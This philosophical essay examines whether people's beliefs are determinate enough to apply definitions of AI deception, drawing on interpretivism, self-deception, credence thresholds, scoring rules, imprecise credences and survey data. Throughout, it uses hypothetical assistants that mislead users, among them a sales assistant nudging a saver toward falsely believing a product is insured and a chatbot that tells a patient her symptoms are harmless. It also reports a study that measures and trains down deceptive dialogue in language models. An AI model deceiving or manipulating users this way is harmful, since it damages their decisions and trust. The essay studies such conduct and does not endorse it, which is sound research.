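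Now suppose Brown and Jones bet on what a woman called Ella will do. Their interpretations agree about most, but not all, of her beliefs and desires. When their predictions differ, each sometimes wins, and neither can use the results to improve his interpretation. Even a dramatic success need not show that one interpretation is better. If Brown foresees that Ella will kill herself and Jones doesn't, Jones can count his mistake as one of the errors he expected, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Events in Ella's brain just before her death would have favoured Brown's prediction, but Dennett replies that anyone who had followed such details would have given up interpreting her and started studying the mechanism.

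Such ties need not be very rare, because two interpretations can tie even when one is less accurate, as Jones's is, but simpler. Dennett thinks that how much accuracy is worth giving up for simplicity depends on how dangerous errors are and how much effort one can spare. Without a fixed way to weigh simplicity against accuracy, neither Jones's interpretation nor Brown's has to be better overall.

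Dennett therefore rejects Davidson's comparison with temperature scales. Brown and Jones expect different things of Ella, whereas choosing Celsius over Fahrenheit never makes a forecaster lose a bet.

Representationalists can object that a tie between interpreters shows only that the interpreters lack information. What is stored in Ella's brain could make Brown right and Jones wrong, whatever their winnings. Dennett concedes that Jerry Fodor's theory of stored beliefs could be true, and says only that it goes well beyond the evidence. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* raises a related doubt about Davidson, whom it quotes as choosing to "adopt the stance of a radical interpreter" when asking what belief is. An argument that starts there can show that interpreters would be unable to choose between two accounts of a person. Concluding that neither account is correct requires a further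 premise, that belief is nothing more than what an interpreter could discover.

### What Ana's deposit reveals

Some simple decision theory shows how two interpretations of Ana can fit the same act. Suppose she is deciding whether to invest a certain sum. Let c be her confidence that the product is insured, G her gain if it is, and L her loss if it is not, where G and L reflect how much the outcomes matter to her. If she wants the best result on average, she invests if

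c × G > (1 − c) × L,

which is the same as c > L/(G + L).

Investing therefore shows only that her confidence is above a certain level, and that level depends on what she wants. If the loss would matter as much to her as the gain (L = G), her confidence must be above 0.5. If it would matter four times as much (L = 4G), her confidence must be above 0.8. If it would matter only a quarter as much (L = G/4), her confidence need only be above 0.2, so she could invest while thinking that the product probably isn't insured.

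Her half deposit is more informative, because she accepted the risk for one half of her money and refused it for the other. Suppose one interpreter thinks that losing the first half would matter to her as much as the gain from investing it, and that losing the second half, her emergency fund, would matter four times as much as the gain. Then her confidence that the product is insured is between 0.5 and 0.8. Another interpreter thinks she is much less worried about losses, so that losing the first half would matter only a quarter as much as the gain, and losing the second half would matter as much as the gain. Then her confidence is between 0.2 and 0.5. Both interpretations predict the deposit she made, but on the first she thinks the product is probably insured, and on the second she thinks it probably isn't.

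More choices can narrow the range quickly. An experimenter could offer Ana tickets that pay $100 if the product is insured. If she would buy one at $50 but not at $75, her confidence is between 0.5 and 0.75, and each further offer priced at the midpoint halves the range. Starting from no information, ten such offers would fix her confidence to within a thousandth. This works only if her confidence stays the same throughout, which rules out the divided Ana. The sums must also be small enough that each dollar matters to her about as much as the last, and a dollar must matter equally to her whether or not the product is insured.

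Her bets can't confirm that last assumption. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane explained the general problem in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). A utility is a number for how much an outcome matters to someone, and it is state-dependent if the same prize matters more in some states of the world than in others. Let u be the value to Ana of an extra dollar if the product is insured, and v its value if it isn't. A $70 ticket that pays $100 wins her $30 or loses her $70. If $70 is the most she would pay, then

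c × u × 30 = (1 − c) × v × 70.

If u and v are equal, c is 0.7. But perhaps a dollar would matter twice as much to her if the product were uninsured, because the rest of her savings would then be at risk. Then c is about 0.82. Or perhaps she is saving for a house that she can buy only if her savings are safe, so a dollar would matter three times as much if the product were insured. Then c is about 0.44, and she thinks the product is slightly more likely to be uninsured than insured.

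Other bets on the same question don't narrow down her confidence. In the value of every such bet, c appears only multiplied by u, and 1 − c only multiplied by v. An interpreter can therefore raise c, lower u and raise v to compensate, and leave the value of every bet unchanged. Any confidence strictly between 0 and 1 will fit all of them. Her response to new evidence doesn't help either. If a newspaper report halves her odds that the product is insured, it halves them on all these interpretations, so they all predict the same change in her bets.

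Charity excludes most of these possibilities. Dennett's rule is to attribute the desires a person ought to have, and Ana's desires would have to be very strange for her confidence to be 0.01. But worrying about one's other savings and wanting to buy a house are both ordinary, so the rule allows both. An interpreter could ask Ana which she had in mind, and would usually get a helpful answer, but relying on it would mean using evidence other than her bets. Someone who thinks confidence is a real inner state can say that Ana has a particular value of c that her bets don't reveal, but an interpretivist can say this only if something else in her conduct favours one value over the others.

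### What does a self-deceived person believe?

Self-deception is a good test of interpretivism because philosophers have been describing the same few cases in incompatible ways for decades. In a well-known case from Amélie Rorty, Dr Androvna, a cancer specialist, ignores or misdescribes her own symptoms, which any medical student would recognise as signs of an incurable cancer. She deflects her friends' attempts to talk about her condition. Yet she is drawing up a detailed will, although she is young and has never been one to plan her finances. She has also begun to write effusive letters to distant friends and relatives, hinting at farewell.

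*Against the Deflationary Account of Self-Deception* (Porcher 2012) sets out the main accounts of what a self-deceived person believes. Davidson and others say she holds two contradictory beliefs, which a division in her mind keeps apart. Robert Audi says she unconsciously believes the unwelcome truth but is disposed to avow the opposite sincerely. Alfred Mele says she has a single false belief, which she holds because her wishes have biased her treatment of the evidence. Porcher thinks she can't accurately be said to believe either the truth or its opposite. He quotes Eric Funkhouser's claim that the failure to say exactly what self-deceivers believe reflects "a real indeterminacy" rather than our limited knowledge.

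These proposals matter for definitions of deception. Suppose Androvna had described her symptoms to a chatbot trained to keep users happy, and it had told her they were harmless. The transcript would be the same whichever proposal is right. If Mele is right about her, the chatbot gave her a false belief. If she has two contradictory beliefs, it gave her a false belief alongside a true one. On Audi's account, she never came to believe that she was well, so under the traditional definition the chatbot didn't deceive her about that. On Porcher's account, there is no plain answer to whether it deceived her.

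Porcher argues for indeterminacy mainly by arguing against Mele. To explain the will and the letters, Mele adds that Androvna thinks there is a significant chance that she has cancer. Porcher takes this to mean that her confidence that she is well varies between 0.5 and 1. But he argues that she seems more confident that she is ill than that she is well when she is writing farewell letters, so her confidence that she is well must sometimes fall below 0.5. Porcher thinks that if Mele lets it range from 0 to 1, Mele is no longer attributing a belief that explains or predicts anything.

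The will is weaker evidence than Porcher supposes, for the same reason that Ana's deposit was. Androvna would benefit from having a will ready if she were dying, and would waste some effort drafting it if she were well. If the benefit would matter 19 times as much to her as the wasted effort, she should draft a will as soon as she thinks there is more than a 1 in 20 chance that she is dying. Lynch (2012) similarly argues in *On the "Tension" Inherent in Self-Deception* that people who are uncertain naturally prepare for both possibilities, so mixed conduct doesn't require contradictory beliefs. The farewell letters are harder to explain this way, although a warm letter also takes little effort to write.

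Lynch thinks self-deceivers usually end up with more confidence than their evidence supports, without being fully convinced. He draws on an experiment by Ziva Kunda in which students read an article linking caffeine to a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee rated how convinced they were at about 3 on a six-point scale, compared with about 3.5 for everyone else. In a later replication with a nine-point scale, the averages were 5.6 and 6.72. These results suggest that wishes usually shift people's confidence only modestly. But they are group averages, as Lynch notes, and a few women who rejected the article outright could have produced much of the difference.

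Some people's conduct conflicts too sharply for this explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes a pupil who says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results, hurries away from her teacher, and dreads reading the teacher's emails. Lynch classes cases of deep conflict as escapism, in which a person knows the truth and avoids thinking about it. On this view, people who are unsure and people who know both have a determinate belief. But it doesn't tell us which kind the pupil is, and an interpreter could explain much of what she does either way. A bad mark would be news to her only if she is unsure, but she might look miserable on reading it in either case.

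None of this proves that there is no fact about what such people believe. Philosophers can disagree for decades about a question that has an answer, and part of this disagreement may be about which states should be called "belief". Sophie Archer, whose view the encyclopedia also reports, denies that the self-deceived have indeterminate beliefs. She thinks they believe neither the welcome proposition nor the unwelcome one, and that ordinary words such as "hope", "suspicion" and "anxiety" describe them well enough. Brown's and Jones's interpretations both fit Ella, but Porcher holds that no attribution of belief fits Androvna, so his indeterminacy is closer to Schwitzgebel's than to a tie between interpreters. An interpretivist would see a tie in Androvna's case if Mele's and Audi's accounts seemed to explain her conduct equally well.

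### Does enough conduct settle the matter?

Dennett thinks radically different interpretations of a human being are "practically negligible", however interesting they are in theory. We could say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, he argues, but the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say its states are about heat. If we gave it eyes to see people shivering, ears to hear complaints, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it would work in fewer and fewer other settings. People have far more such connections to their surroundings. Dennett borrows a comparison with codebreaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy. If each letter stands for another, the coded word XQZ could be "cat", "dog" or "sun", but a whole page of code will almost never have two unrelated solutions that both make sense.

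This is a good answer to the worry that Ana might have no beliefs about banks, or that everything she says about money might be about something else. It is less helpful with a single belief. To apply a definition of deception, we need to know whether Ana believes that this product is insured, and two interpretations could agree about her job, her family and nearly everything else but disagree about that. In the codebreaking comparison, her belief about the insurance is like a disputed word that occurs only once or twice on a long page, because very little of what she has done bears directly on it.

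An interpretivist can also consider what Ana would have done in other circumstances. That would rule out many interpretations, including some that fit everything she actually did. For example, if she would have deposited everything had a friend confirmed the insurance, that would count against the interpretation that she was keeping the other half for her roof. But some interpretations would remain, because even a complete list of the bets she would accept doesn't determine how confident she is unless something else determines what she wants.

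Dennett makes an exception for people who deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. In such cases, he says, interpretation fails to give "clear, stable verdicts", and there is no fact about exactly which beliefs the person has. He adds that when and why this happens is an objective matter, so an interpreter can't just declare a hard case indeterminate. Some of the people a definition of deception most needs to cover may fall under this exception. A saver who badly wants a product to be safe, and asks an assistant that is trying to sell it, may be partly deceiving herself by the time she says "yes".

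## Do degrees of confidence solve the problem?

The uncertain Ana is 70 percent confident that the savings product is insured. The difficulty is turning that number into a yes or no answer to whether she believes it. The simplest way is the threshold view, on which a person believes a proposition if her confidence in it is above a fixed level. If the level is 60 percent, the assistant gave Ana a false belief, but at 90 percent it didn't.

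Schwitzgebel doubts that a single number can describe people such as Geraldine, and Ana's bets may not reveal hers. If Ana always has an exact credence, a definition of deception based on the threshold view is precise, because every credence is either above the threshold or not, but it can still give very odd results.

### A level for belief

Suppose the assistant persuades Ana gradually. Her credence starts at 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, and each message multiplies her odds by 1.2. Odds of r to 1 correspond to a credence of r/(1 + r), so the first message raises her credence to 0.545. After twelve messages her odds are about 8.9 to 1 and her credence is 0.899. After thirteen they are about 10.7 to 1 and her credence is 0.915.

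If the level is 0.9, Ana first has a false belief after the thirteenth message, so only that message deceived her. Yet every message changed her odds by the same factor, and the thirteenth raised her credence by only 0.015, a third as much as the first. We could instead judge the conversation as a whole and count all thirteen messages as part of the deception. But an assistant that stopped after twelve would not have deceived her. An assistant that raised a customer's credence from 0.05 to 0.85 would not have deceived the customer either, but one that raised it from 0.89 to 0.91 would have.

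It is hard to justify choosing one level over another. In *Lying as a scalar phenomenon*, Marsili (2014) discusses a similar problem about how far from true a speaker must think a statement is for it to count as a lie. If a statement he places halfway between false (0) and true (1) is a lie, then one he places at 0.51 seems to be a lie too, and so does one at 0.52, until every statement is a lie. Marsili also argues that nobody can feel the difference between 0.49 and 0.51, and that lying, as a conscious choice, can't depend on a difference the liar doesn't notice. This second argument doesn't apply to Ana, because falling for a falsehood isn't a choice.

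Marsili ultimately requires only that the speaker think his statement more likely false than true. The equivalent threshold for Ana's belief would be 0.5. That is less arbitrary than 0.9, but it makes believing something very easy. A poker player who thinks it barely more likely than not that her opponent has the better hand would count as believing that he does. And an assistant that raised a customer's credence from 0.51 to 0.99 would not have given her a new belief.

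Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, compares requiring a belief in the definition of lying to defining theft as taking property worth at least $100. That definition of theft would need a reason to exclude taking $40. A legislature might have one, such as sparing the police from investigating small cases, but Krauss doubts that philosophers have a similar reason for requiring belief.

A regulator could still set thresholds of confidence. In an essay in Clarke and Staffel's *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (2022), Roger Clarke imagines a country, Freedonia, where couples can be married to a greater or lesser degree. Above one degree, a court can't make spouses testify against each other, and above another, they inherit before blood relatives. A law on AI deception could likewise set one level of confidence for fines and another for refunds. Such a law would be precise if people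 had exact credences, but the legislature would choose the levels to suit its aims, so they wouldn't show when Ana starts to believe something.

Choosing a sensible level wouldn't help with lotteries. Suppose Ana knows nothing about a lottery, and an assistant truthfully tells her that it is fair and that exactly one of its 100 tickets will win. Her credence that each ticket will lose is now 0.99. If the level is 0.9, she believes of each ticket that it will lose. One of those 100 beliefs is false, and she got it from a true description. Her beliefs are also inconsistent, because she believes that one of the tickets will win.

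Under the traditional definition, the assistant didn't deceive anyone, because it didn't believe that any particular ticket would win. It may still have deceived people under Park and colleagues' definition. The same description would give every listener exactly one false belief, which is certainly systematic. If the assistant described the lottery to steer people from gambling to the savings product, it was also pursuing an outcome other than the truth.

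Raising the level only requires a bigger lottery. For any level t below 1, a fair lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets has the same effect, so 1,001 tickets are enough for a level of 0.999.

Clarke mentions two theories that avoid the inconsistency. One identifies belief with a credence of exactly 1. On this theory, Ana doesn't believe that any particular ticket will lose, but she also doesn't believe that the product is insured when her credence is 0.999. The assistant could keep sending its messages forever without deceiving her, because repeatedly multiplying her odds by 1.2 never makes her certain.

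The other is Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory. It says that a person believes something only if her credence in it is high and would stay high if she learned any other proposition to which she already gives at least some minimum credence. If Ana learned that the winner was ticket 1 or ticket 2, her credence that ticket 1 will lose would drop from 0.99 to 0.5. She gives that proposition about the winner a credence of 0.02, so if the minimum is 0.02 or lower, she doesn't believe that ticket 1 will lose.

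But the theory requires us to set two levels instead of one. Suppose Ana's credence that the product is insured reaches 0.92, and she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the assistant's maker earns a commission. If she learned that it did, her credence would fall to 0.4. Whether she now believes the product is insured depends on whether a belief has to survive news that she considers only 10 percent likely.

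### Movement away from the truth

We could also ask whether the assistant moved Ana's credences away from the truth, instead of whether she has a belief. Krauss calls the resulting loss of accuracy "epistemic damage". People act on their credences, so they tend to get less of what they want when those credences are less accurate. Krauss is mainly interested in the damage a liar expects to do, but deception depends on the damage actually done. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, use the same idea to define when a signal misleads an animal or a person. On this approach, a bluff by Pluribus can deceive a player without giving her a false belief. Tarsney also uses the distance between states of belief, but for a different comparison.

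A scoring rule is a formula that measures how far a set of credences is from the truth. We assign 1 to a true proposition and 0 to a false one. The absolute error is the distance between a credence and that number, and the squared error, or Brier score, is the square of that distance. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the credence a person gives to the right answer. When Ana's credence in the insurance rises from 0.5 to 0.7, her absolute error rises from 0.5 to 0.7, her squared error from 0.25 to 0.49, and her logarithmic score from 0.69 to 1.20.

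She is further from the truth under all three rules. The rules always give the same result for a single yes-or-no question because, as Fallis and Lewis note, a person whose credence falls in the true answer and rises in the only false one has become less accurate on any measure. So when there is one such question and the person's credence is precise, the definition gives an exact result. If the product is uninsured, the assistant misled Ana exactly when it raised her credence that the product is insured, and each of the thirteen messages misled her.

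The two rules give different measures of the damage each message did. The first message raised her squared error by 0.048 and the thirteenth by only 0.028, but the first raised her logarithmic score by 0.095 and the thirteenth by 0.165. A regulator who wanted to set a separate fine for each message would have to choose a rule, even though the assistant would be guilty of all thirteen under either one.

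The new definition is also very broad. Raising someone's credence in a falsehood from 0.5 to 0.5001 counts as misleading her, and requiring a minimum amount of damage would add another cut-off that needs a justification. An honest forecast can also count as misleading. If a forecaster says there is an 80 percent chance of rain and it stays dry, the forecast will have made most of the audience more confident in a falsehood. The definition's condition on the speaker has to keep such cases from counting as deception.

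The definition is also too narrow. Suppose Ana's credence is already 0.7, and she is about to read a leaflet that would lower it to 0.1. The assistant tells her not to bother. Her credence stays at 0.7, so we find no damage if we compare it before and after, even though the assistant kept her from becoming less confident. To count this as deception, we would have to compare her credence with what it would have been if the assistant had said nothing, which is harder to find out.

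### Several questions at once

Looking at one proposition at a time still gives the wrong result about the lottery. Suppose Ana didn't know how many tickets would win, and at first had a credence of 0.5 that each would lose. The true description raised all these credences to 0.99, which moved her away from the truth about the winning ticket. Adding up her squared errors over all the tickets solves this. The total fell from 25 to 0.99, so the description made her much more accurate overall.

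When we add up errors, the choice of scoring rule can decide whether someone was misled at all. Suppose the product allows withdrawals at any time and is uninsured. Ana begins with a credence of 0.5 in each fact. After talking to the assistant, she has a credence of 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Her total absolute error has fallen from 1.0 to 0.9, but her total squared error has risen from 0.50 to 0.65. The table also shows a conversation that leaves her with credences of 0.99 and 0.27.

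| Credences in the two truths | Total absolute error | Total squared error | Total logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (before) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 1.71 |
| 0.99 and 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 1.32 |

A good reason to distrust absolute error is that it is not strictly proper. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a person minimizes her expected penalty only by reporting her actual credence. Suppose Ana's credence is 0.7 and she reports r. Under absolute error, she expects a penalty of 0.7 × (1 − r) + 0.3 × r, or 0.7 − 0.4r, so she expects certainty to score better than her actual credence, and her best report is 1. Under squared error, her best report is 0.7.

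The squared and logarithmic rules are both strictly proper, but they give opposite results for the last row of the table. The assistant misled her according to the squared rule but brought her closer to the truth according to the logarithmic rule. Fallis and Lewis report that formal epistemologists have not settled which measure is correct, or whether there is a single correct one.

The verdict also depends on which questions we include and how we weight them. If we add up the errors, an assistant can offset a lie with unimportant truths. Suppose it raises Ana's credence in a falsehood from 0.5 to 1, and does the same for her credence in four facts about the bank's opening hours. Her total error falls under every rule except the logarithmic one, which gives an infinite penalty for being certain of a falsehood. Giving more weight to the insurance question would fix this, but someone would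 have to choose the weights. Ana's own priorities are a natural choice, if she has definite ones.

Even on a single topic, whether someone has moved closer to the truth can depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose Ana gives a credence of 1/3 to each of three possibilities: the product is on sale and insured, it is on sale and uninsured, or the bank has withdrawn it. The assistant truthfully says that it is still on sale, so she now gives 1/2 to each of the first two. In fact it is uninsured. If the question is whether the bank is selling an insured product, her credence in the false answer rose from 1/3 to 1/2, so she moved away from the truth. But if the question is which of the three possibilities is true, her total squared error fell from 0.67 to 0.50, so she moved closer.

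Fallis and Lewis use a similar case, a ball hidden under one of three cups, against the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who counts a signal as misleading if it raises the probability of any false possibility. His definition implies that someone who turns over an empty cup has been misled, because one of the two remaining cups is also empty and now seems more likely to hold the ball. Fallis and Lewis also describe two pieces of evidence that each mislead by Skyrms's definition, although together they raise the probability of the truth and lower that of every falsehood. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez similarly objects that Skyrms's theory counts some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

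Judging all the possibilities together avoids these results, but it also excludes some cases that look like deception. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. When the mimicry was new, the signal made a mate seem much more likely than a predator. Once predator and prey have adapted to each other, the male can infer from the signal only that one or the other is there, and their relative probabilities stay the same. His probabilities become more accurate, so on Fallis and Lewis's definition the signal doesn't deceive him. They accept this, and say that the female is sneaky but not deceptive. By the same reasoning, a fraudster whose customers know exactly how common such frauds are could claim not to be deceiving them.

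### A score for conversations

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, turned movement away from the truth into a working measure, which they call belief misalignment. They describe the world by a list of k facts, each true (1) or false (0). Write φ for the list of correct values, b₀ for the listener's beliefs about those facts before the speaker has said anything, b₁ for her beliefs at the end, and n for the number of things the speaker says. Then

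belief misalignment = (|φ − b₁| − |φ − b₀|) / n,

where the vertical bars mean that we add up the absolute errors over the k facts. A positive score means that the listener ended up further from the truth.

After the thirteen messages, Ana's score would be (0.915 − 0.5)/13, or about 0.032. Adding thirteen remarks about the weather would halve the score, although she would be just as wrong about the insurance. The formula also uses absolute error, so it gives a slightly negative score to the assistant that left her with credences of 0.9 and 0.2.

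Abdulhai and colleagues also give a formal model of a listener. She starts with some credences and assumes that anything the speaker says about a fact is true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. She updates her credences accordingly, so if ε is 0.05 and her credence in a claim is 0.5, hearing the claim raises it to 0.95. She then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. This makes her trusting but otherwise rational, which matters because the measure would overstate deception if she read too much into small hints and understate it if she were stubbornly sceptical.

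In the experiments, language models played both the speaker and the listener, in four kinds of conversation:

- A seller tries to get a buyer to come and see a house.
- A nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy.
- A charity worker asks for a donation.
- Two players bargain over books, hats and balls that are worth different amounts to each of them.

Twenty people then rated how deceptive the speaker was, on a scale from 1 to 5, across 60 conversations, 15 of each kind. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.788 with their ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. Four other measures had weaker correlations: the size of the change in the listener's beliefs, whether towards the truth or away from it (0.738); the share of remarks that a language model judged deceptive (0.672); the share it judged false (0.609); and its ratings of how deceptive each remark was (0.584).

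These results support looking at the effect on the listener as well as at the speaker's words. In one illustration, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the support agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". The customer comes away falsely believing that the laptop is light, has a long battery life and has a touchscreen. Counting lies would miss this because the agent never says anything clearly false. However, the correlation of 0.788 is only slightly higher than the closest rival's 0.738. With only 60 conversations, its 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.67 to 0.87, so the difference could well be due to chance.

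There is a bigger problem with using the measure to find out what a person believes. A language model estimated the listener's beliefs from the conversation, and nobody checked those estimates against what a human listener believed. The human raters judged only how deceptive the speaker was, so the correlation shows that the measure tracks people's impressions of deception, but not that the credences in the formula match any person's.

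One of their own examples shows how the guesses can go wrong. An honest seller says a house is in a very quiet neighbourhood. The buyer replies that she would prefer one that wasn't quiet. In the next set of beliefs the model attributes to her, she thinks the neighbourhood isn't quiet, although the seller has said nothing to suggest that. The model seems to have mistaken her preference for a belief. In the set after that, she again thinks the neighbourhood is quiet.

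The guesses in this and the other worked examples are all 0 or 1, and the published prompt calls for a single integer. This hides the disagreement between absolute and squared error, because an error of 0 or 1 equals its own square. It also brings back the threshold, because the uncertain Ana's credence of 0.7 would have to be recorded as 0 or 1. The language model's output would in effect determine whether she believed that the product was insured.

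Abdulhai and colleagues also trained a model to lower its belief misalignment score. On the house-selling task, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, averaged 0.49 (after rescaling to run from 0 to 1). The trained version averaged 0.11, a reduction of 77.6 percent, but its average reward was also lower, at 0.40 instead of 0.53. A language model judged the trained version much less likely to mislead a simulated buyer. How much less it would mislead a human buyer depends on how well the judging model's guesses about the buyer's beliefs match human beliefs.

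They also point out that a true statement can mislead. A buyer who hears, correctly, that a house has many bathrooms may wrongly infer that it has many bedrooms. And falsely calling a small house big could lead her to believe, correctly, that it has many bedrooms. They kept such connections between facts out of their experiments because human raters would have found them difficult to judge. In real conversations about money or health, most facts are connected, so the verdict would often depend on which facts were on the list.

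### When no single number fits

All of this assumed that Ana has an exact credence, but she might not. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, describe an urn of ten balls. You know that three are red, but you know nothing about the other seven. The chance of drawing a red ball is at least 0.3, but you have no reason to favour 0.4 over 0.8. Many philosophers think that you should then have an imprecise credence, a state of confidence represented by a set or range of numbers because no single number fits. Here the range would run from 0.3 to 1. The set can also have gaps. If a coin comes from a factory that makes only two kinds, one that lands heads a quarter of the time and one that lands heads three quarters of the time, your credence in heads might consist of only 0.25 and 0.75.

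We can think of an imprecise credence as a committee whose members each have a precise credence. If Ana's range moves from 0.4–0.6 to 0.6–0.8 because every member became more confident of a falsehood, she has clearly moved away from the truth. But news can also move the members in opposite directions.

Suppose Ana knows that someone has tossed a fair coin, and her credence that it landed heads is exactly 0.5. Let X be the proposition that a certain foreign bank is solvent. She knows almost nothing about X, and her credence in it ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. She is sure that the coin has nothing to do with the bank. An assistant that knows both answers then truthfully tells her that the coin landed heads if and only if X is true.

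Take a member of the committee whose credence in X is x. Before the news, she gives a probability of 0.5 × x to heads with X true, and 0.5 × (1 − x) to tails with X false. These are the only combinations that fit what the assistant said, and together they have a probability of 0.5. Her new credence in heads is therefore

(0.5 × x) / 0.5 = x.

The same is true of every member, so Ana's credence in heads spreads from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9, an effect called dilation. If the assistant had instead told her that the coin landed heads if and only if X was false, each member's new credence would have been 1 − x, which covers the same range. So Ana could have known beforehand that either answer would leave her with this range.

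Suppose the coin landed tails and X is false. The member with x = 0.1 has moved much closer to the truth about the coin, with its squared error falling from 0.25 to 0.01, while the error of the member with x = 0.9 has risen from 0.25 to 0.81. The middle of the range is still 0.5. Because there is only one yes-or-no question here, every scoring rule would agree on whether each member moved closer to the truth or further from it, but these results don't determine whether the assistant moved Ana away from the truth.

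Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that a scoring rule for whole ranges of credence can't be strictly proper if it gives a single number that changes smoothly with the range. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler slightly generalised the theorem. An example with one proposition shows the basic reason. Suppose we score precise credences by squared error, and we want to give the range 0.6–0.8 a penalty of 0.10 if the proposition is true and 0.50 if it is false. A precise credence of 0.684 also has a penalty of 0.10 if the proposition is true, but only 0.47 if it is false. It is never worse than the range and sometimes better, so someone with the range would have no accuracy-based reason to keep it. If we lower the range's second penalty to 0.45, the range is never worse than 0.684 and sometimes better, so someone with a credence of 0.684 should give it up. The only other possibility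 is to give both the same penalties, but then the rule provides no reason to prefer either one.

Philosophers disagree about how to respond. James Joyce would give up the assumption that a single number can measure inaccuracy. This fits the coin case well, since there may be no answer to whether Ana is more or less accurate than before. But a definition of deception based on inaccuracy would then sometimes leave open whether deception had occurred.

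Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler keep the numbers and give up strict immodesty, the requirement that a rational person regard only her own state of belief as rational. They think this requirement is too strong. If Jules is 0.9 confident of rain and Jim is 0.901 confident, Jules needn't think Jim irrational. On their approach, a range can have the same penalties as some precise credence. The definition would then always yield an answer, but it might treat Ana's dilated credence in heads exactly like the 0.5 she started with, which would imply that nothing had happened to her.

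According to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb take the theorem as a further reason to reject imprecise credences. That would be a conclusion about which credences are rational. People may have imprecise credences anyway, and a definition of deception has to cover irrational people too.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove a similar result. If a fixed scoring rule never gives a forecaster with a range a reason to misreport it, the rule must give every report the same score, which makes it useless. They get around this by involving the person who will use the forecast. She tells the forecaster that she will combine the numbers in the range using weights drawn at random after the report, and she says how likely different weights are. Because the forecaster can't tailor the report to particular weights, the best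 strategy is to report the whole range truthfully. This could help a researcher find out what Ana's range is, but it doesn't give a neutral measure of how far the range is from the truth, because the average score depends on the probabilities the user chose for the weights.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* that ordinary scoring rules can also reveal a range, by finding out which precise forecasts a person would accept. But which forecasts she accepts depends on how she makes decisions when her credence is imprecise. Suppose her credence in heads is the pair 0.25 and 0.75 from the coin factory. If she accepts any forecast that at least one member of her committee thinks best, she will accept 0.25 and 0.75. If she rejects a forecast only when every member prefers the same alternative, she will accept everything from 0.25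 to 0.75. If she wants the best worst case, she will accept only 0.5 under squared error, or only about 0.577 under another strictly proper rule that they describe. An experimenter who didn't know how she makes decisions could therefore conclude that she has two credences, a continuous range or a single number.

We could still make the definition precise by adding a rule for ranges. For example, we could say that an assistant misleads Ana only if every number in her range moves away from the truth. But the rule works only if her range has exact ends, and saying that it stops at 0.8 rather than 0.81 is at least as artificial as saying that her credence was 0.7 rather than 0.71.

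## What do experiments show about how settled people's beliefs are?

Philosophers can describe people with in-between beliefs or imprecise credences, but finding out how common such people are requires observation. Much of the evidence comes from psychologists and political scientists who were studying other things. They asked people about the same matter more than once, or in more than one way, and often got answers that didn't match.

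Mismatched answers could come from noisy measurement. Ana might have a settled belief about the insurance but misread the question, click the wrong button, or say what she thinks the interviewer wants to hear. At least one of her answers would then be wrong, just as at least one of two nurses must be wrong if they disagree about a patient's height. The mismatch could also come from indeterminate belief, in which case Ana has no settled belief for her answers to report correctly or incorrectly. Similarly, two surveyors who disagree about the length of a coastline may both have measured well, because the length depends on how closely they follow the inlets.

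### Asking the same question twice

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, studied Americans who answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Answers two years apart had correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.5. Converse concluded that many people had no attitude on these issues and answered more or less at random, for two reasons. The overall split of opinion hardly moved, so if people had really changed their minds, those who switched one way would have had to balance those who switched the other way almost exactly. Answers four years apart also matched about as well as answers two years apart, whereas steady changes of mind would have made them match less well.

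*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 reply, used the same interviews to reject the claim that only 20 to 30 percent of the public had true attitudes. It argued that a person's answers can vary over time even if she has an attitude that doesn't fluctuate randomly.

When interviews are two years apart, people may really have changed their minds in between. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, avoided this problem by repeating a question within one survey. Respondents typically chose between two imaginary candidates, each described by a list of attributes, then answered a few similar questions, then saw the first one again. In earlier surveys with this design, none of 9,472 people mentioned seeing a repeated question. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23 percent of respondents changed their answer, compared with the 50 percent expected if everyone had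 tossed a coin. Answers were also unstable in a 1948 election study, in which between 11 and 33 percent of people reported a different vote choice a month later.

We can't tell from the 23 percent figure how many people lack a settled answer. Suppose everyone has a usual answer and gives it with probability p. The chance that two answers from the same person differ is then 2p(1 − p), which equals 0.23 when p is about 0.87. So everyone might have a definite opinion and misreport it a little more than one time in eight. The figure would also be 23 percent if 54 percent of people never wavered and the other 46 percent chose their answer by coin toss each time, because half of that second group would change their answer.

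Asking people four times would separate these possibilities. If everyone is slightly unreliable, about 8 percent of people should split their answers two and two, compared with about 17 percent if there are two kinds of people. Asking only three times wouldn't be enough, because about 65 percent of people would give the same answer all three times either way.

Jenke and King tested whether people change their answers because survey questions are badly written. They compared four questions from a national election survey with improved versions, and none of the improvements made a statistically significant difference to how often answers changed. Political elites also give much steadier answers than the public to identical questions, which would be surprising if the wording were the main cause.

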